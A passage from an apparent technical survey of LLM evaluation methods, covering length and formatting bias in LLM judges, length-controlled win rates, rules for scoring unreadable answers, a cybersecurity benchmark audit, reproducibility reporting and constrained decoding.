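| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% |

A correction that made judges agree more with people in English could make them agree less in Hindi. The difference may not be due to language, since the English set also included more kinds of tasks and used different models. Only one annotator labelled each pair, although another person reviewed the label.

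Reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to catch its errors. In a check covering three languages, people read explanations without seeing the replies. When the judge's verdict was wrong, its explanation still supported that verdict 87 percent of the time. An explanation can cite a long reply's thoroughness as a strength without showing that the user needed the extra material.

The main objection to treating this preference as a bias is that longer answers often contain more information. Suppose one reply about removing red wine from a carpet says to blot the stain, and another also explains how to test a cleaning product first. The second is longer and probably better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that comes from the amount of information. Borisov and colleagues summarise the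 result as showing that longer replies win more often mainly because they contain more information.

But more information is not always better. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a simple question needed only a short answer, but GPT-4 chose a redundant one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on answers about images. In the original set, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of pairs, and the judges were more than 65 percent accurate. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. The judges had relied heavily on informativeness, which usually matched the better answer in the original set but could not replace checking the image.

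### Whether length changes the ranking

The early AlpacaEval leaderboard gives the clearest evidence that length can change an evaluation's conclusion. Dubois and colleagues ran the same models with an ordinary prompt, a prompt asking them to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, and a prompt asking for as much detail as possible. The table shows the models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary replies.

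| Model | Asked to be concise | Ordinary prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were almost tied. Asking only Claude for detail would have put it 8.6 points ahead. A developer could therefore raise a model's position on the leaderboard by making it write more.

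Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, found a similar bias in models that process audio. They converted text conversations into speech and had the models compare the replies. To test for length bias, they took pairs of replies that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. Every judge favoured the longer reply. Even so, one of them, GPT-4o-Audio, ranked models fairly reliably, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.902 with the human ranking.

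The researchers' two reasons are that ties made up only about 20 percent of the data and that the bias did not consistently help particular models. Suppose people prefer model A on 40 of 100 questions, prefer model B on 40 and see a tie on 20. If a tie counts as half a win, each model has a win rate of 50 percent. A judge that gives every tie to the longer reply would raise A to 60 percent if A's reply is longer in all 20. If each model's reply is longer in 10 of them, the bias cancels out and both stay at 50 percent.

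A ranking can correlate highly with human votes and still put individual models in the wrong place. Before it was corrected for length, AlpacaEval's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the replies of two anonymous models. Controlling for length still moved the June 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places. Length bias is most likely to put two models in the wrong order when they are close in quality but differ consistently in how much they write, as many models in YapBench do.

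### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by estimating what the win rate would be if the model's replies were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(*M* + *L* + *Q*)

*L* = φ × tanh((length of the model's reply − length of the baseline's reply) ÷ σ)

The function logistic(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. *M* is the difference in overall strength between the two models, and *Q* adjusts for instructions on which the model does unusually well or badly. In the length term *L*, σ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so when a reply is already much longer, making it even longer has little effect.

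To get the corrected score, the researchers set *L* to zero, keep *M* and *Q*, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. For example, suppose that on one instruction *M* is −0.4, *Q* is 0, φ is 0.8 and the model's reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Then *L* is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61.

| | Sum | Probability that the judge prefers the model |
|---|---|---|
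| With the length term | −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21 | 55% |
| With the length term set to zero | −0.4 | 40% |

The correction reversed some comparisons on the leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel AI averaged 2,616 characters per reply, and the June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140. The correction lowered the Mistral model's win rate from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and raised GPT-4's from 15.8 to 30.2 percent, which put GPT-4 just ahead. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

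Correcting for length also reduced the effect of prompting for shorter or longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the three prompts, and Mixtral's from 23.0 to 23.7 percent. But the correction did not fully remove the advantage of writing more. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate was 18.2 percent when it was asked to be concise and 30.3 percent when it was asked for detail.

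Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of one model's replies to a few characters. They left a reply whole only if it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the model's failures to short length and predicted that it would do well at normal length. The correction raised its win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent.

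Setting the length term to zero can remove real differences in quality from the score, as well as bias. If a model's replies are longer because they include steps that users need, the regression may attribute part of their advantage to length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* compares human win rates with both automatic scores for three versions of GPT-4's replies.

| GPT-4's replies | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
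|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected scores were closer to people's choices in every row. The correction also ranked the higher-quality replies below the detailed ones, although people preferred the higher-quality ones. These replies all came from one model, whereas the Chatbot Arena correlation concerns differences between models. The correction may therefore make a leaderboard fairer while giving a worse estimate of which reply a user would prefer. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing replies as if they were the same length is a simplification.

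### Later corrections

The 2024 paper's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each reply with a baseline reply of similar length. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about 1.1 points of people's for all three versions. The concise replies, for example, had a win rate of 29.6 percent with people and 28.4 percent with the judge. The method doesn't require estimating the effect of length, but it needs baseline replies of several lengths. It also can't show that a reply is too long, because a padded reply is compared with another long one.

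Other methods control for formatting as well as length. Dubois and colleagues note that an evaluator can add a term to the regression for any suspected bias. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a similar option, called style control, for its human votes. It estimates the strength of each model together with the effects of length, headings, lists and bold text, then ranks the models by strength alone.

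Formatting can affect a judge more than length does. Soumik gave judges pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the filler test, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only about half of the pairs.

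Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, so correcting scores for style, like correcting them for length, can remove real differences in quality. Soumik recommends giving all replies the same formatting before judging them, which avoids the need to estimate the effect of formatting.

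Norman and colleagues suggest that evaluators no longer need to make length a priority when they validate a judge with a standard pairwise prompt. The findings of Mikhailov and colleagues and of Lukassen and colleagues are good reasons to keep testing for length bias, since a judge can wrongly favor either longer or shorter answers. The regression can handle both cases. If a judge penalizes long replies, φ is negative, and setting the length term to zero raises the score of a model that writes more than the baseline. Whether to make that correction depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a user who dislikes padding would want the lower score.

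### Judging against a reference answer

In reference-based judging, the judge also receives the correct answer and decides whether the reply gives it. Length is then less of a problem, because the judge does not have to guess which reply is right. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) shows the difficulty of judging without a reference in a test that pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a longer chain of reasoning that is wrong. The wrong reply appears better supported, so a judge has to solve the problem itself to avoid being misled. With a reference, it could check both final answers against the correct one.

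A language model judge has to decide which answer a long reply gives. Suppose the question is "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the reference answer is 1989. If a reply mentions 1989 but doesn't give it as the final answer, the verdict can depend on whether the judge is instructed to look for the correct answer anywhere in the reply or only as the final answer.

| Reply | Does the correct answer appear? | Does the reply settle on it? |
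|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs on the Cold War, with "the Wall fell in 1989" in the middle | Yes | Yes |
| "1989, or possibly 1990." | Yes | No |
| "It fell in 1989. … The final answer is 1990." | Yes | No |
| "1990. Correction: it was 1989." | Yes | Yes |

A correct answer buried in a long reply is still correct. The judge may overlook it, but should not mark the reply wrong for its length unless the evaluation also tests concision. Long replies can cause judging errors even when the judge has the correct answer, as the label check for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' verifier suggested.

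A judge needs an explicit rule for hedged answers, such as SimpleQA's, which would mark "1989, or possibly 1990" as incorrect. "1989, though demolition continued into 1990" is qualified but not hedged, because it gives one answer and adds a true fact. A judge that considers only the second date would wrongly reject it.

**A later contradiction** is harder to grade, because the order of the statements does not always show which one is the final answer. If a reply explicitly corrects itself, the judge should grade the correction. If it gives two incompatible years without choosing between them, the evaluator can tell the judge to mark it wrong or to record it separately as contradictory. Without such a rule, two judges could interpret the reply the same way and still give different verdicts.

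Lukassen and colleagues ran a related test without reference answers. They replaced the better of two solutions with a version whose reasoning was broken. Besides ordinary judges, they tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. For a typical one of these models, the probability of choosing the solution fell by an average of 0.83 once its reasoning was broken. These models could therefore detect a serious flaw in a longer reply, at least when they could compare it with a sound solution.

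An evaluator could adapt this method to reference-based judging by making three altered copies of each short correct reply. The first would surround the answer with true background, which should leave the verdict unchanged. The second would add a competing answer, and the right verdict would depend on the scoring rule. The third would end by contradicting the original answer, which should change the verdict. Having the judge score the original replies twice would show how often its verdict changes when the reply is the same.

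## Counting answers that break the format: scores, rankings and repeatability

When a model gives a correct answer in the wrong format, the evaluator must decide whether to count it. If the program finds no answer, the evaluator must also decide whether to keep the question in the total. These decisions can change a score by almost 100 percentage points and reorder a ranking.

### Should a correct answer in the wrong format count?

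There is a good case for giving no credit to an answer that breaks the format if a program will use the reply. A security tool that needs a CWE code (an identifier for a type of software weakness, such as CWE-79) cannot use three paragraphs that mention the code halfway through. A buyer needs to know how often a model would reply that way.

Following the format can also be part of the skill under test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks, counts a reply as wrong if the program cannot extract an answer. Its reason is that such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. When Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was given the same instruction in English and Korean to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, extraction failed on 13.33 percent of its English replies and 97.99 percent of its Korean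 ones.

A strict rule is also easy to apply the same way each time. Evaluators who accept other formats have to decide which ones to allow, and their choices may favor models whose usual formats they anticipated.

The argument for crediting a correct answer in the wrong format is that it still shows knowledge, so marking it wrong is a measurement error if the benchmark is presented as a test of only knowledge or reasoning. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none is meant to measure format compliance. Formatting problems are also usually easier to fix than missing knowledge. An engineer can reword a prompt or write a better extractor, but neither will teach a model about software weaknesses it has never learned.

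Evaluators can credit answers that break the format without guessing what the model meant. The audit used GPT-5.4 as a judge and instructed it to extract only what the model had stated, never to improve it. In one reply, Llama-3.3 named the correct weakness but then moved back and forth between other codes without settling on any, so the judge recorded no answer. People checked 120 difficult cases, in which the judge had found no answer or disagreed with a pattern-based extractor, and decided that the judge was correct in 113.

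The Korean result supports both sides. A better extractor later found answers in almost all of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies, so the model had usually answered without using the box. A single score that marks those replies wrong measures neither how much the model knows in Korean nor how badly it follows the format.

Evaluators can avoid this by reporting correctness and compliance separately, much as Zhou and colleagues report strict and loose scores. They should also report how many replies are both correct and compliant, because readers cannot work this out from the other two numbers. If 80 of 100 replies are correct and 75 follow the format, anywhere from 55 to 75 could be both. Software developers need this combined number, while researchers studying a model's knowledge need the correctness score.

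Reporting all three is the best default. The evaluator still has to choose one for the ranking, and should do so before seeing the results, based on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Three denominator rules

Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions. The extractor can read *v* of the replies, and *c* of those are correct. A second method, such as a more flexible pattern or a judge, finds another *k* correct answers among the unreadable replies.

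| Denominator rule | Score | What it assumes about unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | *c* ÷ *n* | None is correct |
| Exclude | *c* ÷ *v* | They are correct as often as the readable ones |
| Recover by a second method | (*c* + *k*) ÷ *n* | The second method finds every correct answer and accepts no wrong ones |

The assumptions apply when the score is meant to measure correctness alone. If 70 of 100 replies are readable and 56 of those are correct, the model scores 56 percent when unreadable replies count as wrong and 80 percent when they are left out. If the second method finds 18 more correct answers among the unreadable replies, the score is 74 percent.

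Excluding unreadable replies is the riskiest rule because a model can raise its score by failing to answer hard questions. Counting those replies as wrong removes that advantage but can greatly understate how often a wordy model is correct. Recovering the answers with a second method usually gives the best estimate of correctness, provided the evaluator applies that method to every model and checks a sample by hand.

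If the extractor has read the other replies correctly, the true accuracy must lie between two limits:

*c* ÷ *n* ≤ true accuracy ≤ (*c* + *n* − *v*) ÷ *n*

Counting every unreadable reply as wrong gives the lower limit, and counting every one as right gives the upper limit. In the example, the limits are 56 and 86 percent. The gap between them equals the share of unreadable replies, so the choice of rule hardly matters if that share is 1 percent.

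Some scores are not percentages of correct answers, and then "count as wrong" requires another decision. AthenaBench, one of the audited benchmarks, asks models to assess how severe software vulnerabilities are on a scale from 0 to 10. It converts the average error into a score:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − average error ÷ 7.7)

The released code excludes unreadable answers, whereas Berriche and colleagues gave each one an error of 10. Suppose half of a model's answers are unreadable and the rest have an average error of 1. The model scores 87.0 if the unreadable answers are excluded, but with the penalty its average error rises to 5.5 and its score falls to 28.6. Under the penalty, a model with more than 77 percent unreadable answers would score zero even if all its other answers were perfect.

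In the audit, this change lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points. Gemma-4, a 31-billion-parameter Google model, fell from 85.4 to zero. A milder penalty would have produced smaller drops, so readers need to know the penalty as well as the rule.

### The cybersecurity audit: same replies, different scores

Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 48,662 questions. Two models were commercial, four were general models with downloadable weights, and four were specialised for cybersecurity. The researchers reconstructed each benchmark's original pipeline and compared it with a standardised one, which keeps the questions and reference answers but uses consistent rules for prompts, generation, extraction and scoring wherever the task allows.

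Some comparisons re-score stored replies, so any difference in scores must come from the new scoring rule. Others generate new replies with a different prompt or setting, so the model may have written something different.

The most extreme result from re-scoring comes from a CTI-Bench task in which models must read a vulnerability description and put the matching CWE code on the last line. The extractor found a code in only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, and both codes were correct. Excluding unreadable replies gave Gemma-4 a score of 100 percent and first place among the ten models, while counting them as wrong gave it 0.2 percent and last place.

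Trying to recover answers would not have helped, because 945 of the other replies contained text but no CWE code. One was just the number 262594 repeated over and over. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 percent under the standardised pipeline, but this was on new replies. That score is evidence that something in the original pipeline kept the model from answering, not that the extractor had missed hundreds of correct answers. The standardised pipeline used Gemma-4's own chat template, among other changes, but the researchers did not test that change separately.

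On RedSage-Bench, by contrast, many stored replies already contained the correct answer. The benchmark's released code calculates three scores from the same replies, with none marked as official. The scores are exact match, prefix match (which checks only the beginning of the reply), and a match based on a pattern search for a letter.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
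| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter first and then continued in prose. RedSage-Qwen3, whose developers also made the benchmark, lost 75 points under exact match. Foundation-Sec scored 79.1 percent under both exact and prefix match, but it ranked fifth of the ten models under exact match and eighth under prefix match because three others rose past it. A model's rank can therefore depend on how other models format their answers.

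A more lenient method does not always recover real answers, as GPT-OSS shows. Its score of 25.5 percent is about what guessing among four options would give. With new replies and the standardised pipeline, it averaged about 85 percent.

### How good an estimate is exclusion?

CTI-Bench also has a multiple-choice task whose released extractor reads the last line. The table gives each model's score on the same stored replies under two denominator rules, and the share of unreadable replies calculated from those two scores. The last column gives each model's score with new replies under the standardised pipeline.

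| Model | Unreadable | Excluded | Counted as wrong | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 10% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 14% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 26% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 63% | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec | 16% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4 | 76% | 52.9% | 12.9% | 74.4% |
| Primus-Merged | 99% | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

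Excluding the replies that the program could not read gives each of the first four models a score within 2.4 points of its standardised one. This is surprisingly close for Llama-3.3, since the program could read only about a third of its replies. Counting the rest as wrong puts Llama-3.3 below Foundation-Sec, although Llama-3.3 scores more than 9 points higher than Foundation-Sec under the standardised pipeline.

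For the last three models, excluding unreadable replies gives a score more than 20 points too low by the same standard. Only 16 percent of Foundation-Sec's replies were unreadable, and even if all of those had been correct, it would have scored about 43 percent, well below 56.4. The extractor may have taken wrong letters from readable replies, or the model may have performed worse under the original setup. The figures do not distinguish between these causes, but they show that a low rate of unreadable replies does not guarantee an accurate score.

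### Changes that required new replies

Several of the largest effects in the audit came from settings that prevented the model from giving a usable answer.

| Benchmark and model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Removed the line break as a stop sequence and let the reasoning finish | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Raised the token limit from 5 to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
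| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Used the sampling settings described in the benchmark's paper | 17.2% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.4 had answered no SecEval questions before the change, because the service it ran on required a limit of at least 16 tokens and rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation program saved the error messages as replies and marked a few correct because they happened to contain the right letter. An evaluator should treat a failed request as a technical fault and repeat it, instead of applying any of the three denominator rules.

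CyberMetric's prompt caused a different problem by telling models always to return their answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied "ANSWER: X" on 404 of the 500 questions, and Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490. The researchers found no recoverable answers in the rejected replies. When they removed the placeholder and generated new replies, all four affected models gave valid answers.

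### How the rankings changed

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark under the standardised pipeline. Gemma-4 rose seven places on both SecEval and AthenaBench, while Primus-Nemotron fell seven on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions from MMLU.

GPT-5.4 was the exception, but the published ranks match the scores only if its original SecEval score is 81.4 percent, which came from the run with the higher token limit. The original setting produced 0.3 percent. With that score, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved by at least three places.

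Chance in the choice of questions does not explain the changes in rank. Berriche and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions and recalculated the ranks. Each of the 35 moves of three places or more went in the same direction in at least 97.7 percent of the samples. The order of models with close scores is less certain. On MMLU-CS, the margin of error for a single score was as much as 7.5 points.

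These rank changes combine the effects of new replies and a new extractor. To separate them, the researchers first compared the original and new replies using the same pattern-based extractor. They then kept the new replies and replaced that extractor with the judge. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

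| Benchmark | Original and standardised pipelines | New replies, same extractor | Same replies, new extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

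The last two columns leave out two tasks about identifying attackers, because a pattern could not reliably match the different names for the same group.

New replies changed the ranking more than new extraction did on five of the eight benchmarks, and they accounted for almost the entire change on AthenaBench. New extraction had the larger effect on SECURE and CyberMetric, and both had large effects on MMLU-CS.

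The last column probably understates how much extraction mattered in the original benchmarks. The researchers measured this using replies to the standardised prompts, which had already fixed some formatting problems. The large differences on RedSage-Bench, for example, came from re-scoring the original replies.

### Cases where extraction made little difference

The BenchHub researchers ran 15 models on 21,541 Korean questions and counted a reply as wrong if their extractor could not find an answer in it. To test whether this had affected their conclusions, they improved the Korean extractor and re-scored the stored replies.

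| Model | Extraction failures before | Extraction failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99% | 1.14% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.77% | 14.81% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 12.64% | 9.28% |

The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 in each group of categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* attributes the small remaining differences mainly to Gemma-3-4B.

A correlation of 0.99 still leaves room for some movement. The usual formula for rankings without ties is:

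ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is each model's change in rank. If one of 15 models rises two places and two others each fall one place, the sum of the squared changes is 6, and ρ is 1 − 36 ÷ 3,360, or about 0.99. The correlation also does not measure changes in the scores themselves. Gemma-3-4B could gain many points but move very little in the ranking if it still scored below most of the larger models.

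The paper's figures for the remaining failures are inconsistent. Another of its tables lists 43.40 percent of Gemma-3-4B's replies and 46.90 percent of Olmo-3-7B's as having no extractable answer, far more than the figures given for the improved extractor. The researchers read 160 replies that the improved extractor could not parse and found a valid answer in only 2. Most of the others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or contained no answer, so counting them as wrong was reasonable.

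Even when answers are extracted reliably, a model's API score may not hold on its chat website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through their APIs and their chat websites. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, removed formatting from the website replies and used the same extraction and grading for both. Their program extracted an answer from 99.9 percent of replies, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98.7 percent of the 1,280 results they checked.

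Accuracy was still 3.4 points higher on average through the API. The average correlation between the API and website rankings was only 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92 and 96 percent, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent.

Extraction errors are too rare to explain the 3.4-point gap. Even if all the unreadable replies came from the websites, they would account for only about 0.2 points. The reviewers mostly checked answers that the program had marked wrong, and such answers made up about 15 percent of website replies. If the program misjudged 1.3 percent of those, the errors would add another 0.2 points. On most benchmarks the reviewers did not check answers marked correct, so they could have missed wrong answers that the program accepted, but both sets of replies went through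 the same program.

The 99.9 percent figure partly reflects careful preparation. For one benchmark, HellaSwag, the researchers added an instruction to answer with a single letter and replaced the runs they had collected without it. The result therefore shows that evaluators can nearly eliminate extraction failures, but it doesn't show that chatbots rarely cause them.

The choice of which questions to count can change a score even when extraction works. On AA-Omniscience, Wang and colleagues excluded questions that a system did not attempt. A system that answered 10 of the 200 questions and got 9 right would score 90 percent under this rule, but 4.5 percent if all 200 questions counted. If a system declines to answer more often on the website than through the API, its two scores cover different questions.

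### When format handling matters

Suppose model A scores higher than model B when unreadable replies count as wrong. The unreadable replies can reverse their order only if

B's share of unreadable replies > A's score − B's score

In the best case for B, all of its unreadable replies are correct and all of A's are wrong, so B's score can rise by at most its share of unreadable replies. On the CTI-Bench multiple-choice task, Qwen3.6 scored 67.2 percent and Foundation-Sec 27.8 percent. About 16 percent of Foundation-Sec's replies were unreadable, much less than the 39.4-point gap, so they could not change the order. Foundation-Sec also scored 3.1 points higher than Llama-3.3, but 63 percent of Llama-3.3's replies were unreadable, so that order is almost no evidence of which model knew more.

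A large share of unreadable replies does not always change a ranking. If every model has the same share and its unreadable replies are correct as often as its readable ones, counting the unreadable replies as wrong reduces all scores by the same proportion. As with length bias, rankings are most vulnerable when models have similar scores but different response styles.

The comparison with the gap covers only replies from which the program extracts nothing, so it does not detect answers that the program misreads, as it may have done with Foundation-Sec. An evaluator therefore also needs to read a sample of the replies that the program scored, including some marked correct. The first models to check are those that score much lower than similar models on one benchmark.

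### What prevents others from repeating a study

Missing settings are the most common obstacle in the audit. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, including the prompt, the token limit, the extractor and the denominator rule. Of these 72 settings, the documentation left out 36, and the published materials contradicted each other on another 8. The remaining 28 were documented and matched the released code. Anyone working from the documentation alone would have to guess a value or choose between conflicting ones for 44 of the 72.

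Only one of the eight benchmarks, MMLU-CS, properly documented its denominator rule, and none documented its stop sequences. CyberMetric's paper and code gave different sampling settings. Switching from the code's settings to the paper's changed whether Primus-Merged was right on 274 of 500 questions, so two research groups could each follow an official source and get very different scores.

Hosted models create another obstacle, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Wang and colleagues used one model under the API name `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, which includes no date, so someone who uses that name later may reach a different version. Dated names such as `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` are more specific, but the companies generally do not disclose which version answers on their websites.

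The websites also add hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce them using system prompts that had circulated publicly, but the average absolute difference between API and website scores barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. For GPT-5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, adding the prompt lowered the API score from 88.3 to 63.0 percent, further from the website score of 91.3 percent. A wrong guess about a hidden setting can therefore move a repeated study's results further from the original ones.

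Even with the same service and settings, replies vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues compared two runs of the same question, both answers were right or both were wrong 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent on the websites. Researchers who repeat the study should therefore expect similar scores, but different results on some questions.

If researchers keep the raw replies, others can test a new extractor or denominator rule even after the model has changed or disappeared. Stored replies allowed the BenchHub researchers to check their Korean results. They also let Berriche and colleagues address the concern that GPT-5.4 had judged its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the 437,508 stored replies of the other nine models and agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on 99.6 percent. GPT-5.4's own score was only 0.22 points higher when it was the judge.

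Researchers who keep only total scores lose this option. They also cannot easily test whether two models differ significantly on the same questions, as Arora and colleagues found in their study of sentiment labels.

### What to report and store

The following list is short enough for an appendix or a file published with the results.

| Report or store | Reason |
|---|---|
| Whether format compliance is part of what the benchmark measures | This determines whether a correct answer in the wrong format should count. |
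| The full prompt, including system prompt, examples and chat template | The prompt sets the requested format, and a mistake in it can stop a model from answering. |
| Token limit, stop sequences and sampling settings | These affect whether the reply contains an answer at all. |
| The extractor's code, or the judge's name, version and prompt | Different extraction rules gave one model 0.3 or 80.0 percent on the same replies. |
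| The scoring and denominator rules, including any penalty for missing answers | The same replies can score 0.2 or 100 percent. |
| For each model, the numbers of questions, readable replies, correct answers and compliant correct answers | Readers can apply other denominator rules and see whether unreadable replies could change the order. |
| Refusals, unattempted questions and failed requests, counted separately | A refusal is the model's behaviour, but a failed request may be the evaluator's mistake. |
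| The exact model version and the date of the run | A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. |
| Every raw reply, with its extracted answer and score | Others can find extraction errors and re-score the replies without running the model again. |

Researchers should save raw replies before any clean-up. Wang and colleagues stored each complete web page and extracted the text later, so they could correct extraction mistakes without asking the chatbot again. If researchers can't publish the replies because of privacy or the need to keep test questions secret, they can still keep them for an independent checker and publish the counts.

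Berriche and colleagues recommend a separate record for each task, readable by both people and software. One record for a whole benchmark may not be enough. AthenaBench's released code, for example, excludes unreadable answers from the total for its severity task but includes them for its other five.

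## Preventing extra text, and what it costs

Evaluators would need fewer extraction and denominator rules if every reply contained only what the prompt asked for. They can ask the model to leave out extra text, use software that blocks it, or let the model answer freely and reformat the answer afterwards. Each method can change the answer's content as well as its format.

### Instructions and examples

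A plain instruction such as "Answer with the letter only" has almost no downside, and some models follow it reliably. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 200 calendar entries in JSON, and all 200 replies had the right structure.

Other models often add text anyway. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to answer GSM8K problems as a JSON object with a "reason" and an "answer". The share of replies that a program could parse ranged from 0.2 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 98.6 percent for Qwen3.5-4B. Two common faults were an explanation before the object and a code fence around it.

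Examples in the prompt can show a model where to put its answer. In another of their tasks, the model had to join the last letters of four names. When a program searched the free-text replies for the answer, adding four examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 33.6 to 55.0 percent. When a larger model read the answers instead, the score fell from 60.7 to 56.7 percent. The examples evidently made the answers easier for the program to find without making more of them correct.

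Evaluators can also automate the search for better prompts. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes AloLab, which repeatedly revises the prompt until a small model keeps to a strict format, without changing the model itself.

### Verbosity settings

Some developers offer a setting for length. OpenAI's *Class ResponseTextConfig*, a page of documentation for its Java library, lists a `verbosity` setting with the values low, medium and high. Lower values give more concise replies, but the page states no maximum length for any of them. By contrast, it promises that a model will match a JSON schema if the developer supplies one. (A schema is a machine-readable list of the required fields and their types.)

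The setting therefore seems to influence the model's verbosity without enforcing a limit. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a user reported that "low" had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The thread also contains what appears to be a hidden instruction that gives the model a target verbosity from 1 to 10. If the setting works this way, it only adds an instruction to the prompt, which the model can fail to follow. These are users' observations, so evaluators should compare the settings on their own prompts. Even a very concise reply may be a full sentence when the program needs a single letter.

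### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the required format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for its API, promises replies that match the developer's schema by this method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. The software turns the schema into a regular expression, and then into a set of states. Each state records how far the reply has got and what may come next.
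2. For each state, it lists in advance all the tokens that would keep the reply valid. This list is called a mask.
3. The model computes the probability of every possible next token as usual.
4. The software looks up the mask for the current state, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one.
5. It picks a token, moves to the next state and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the reply is complete.

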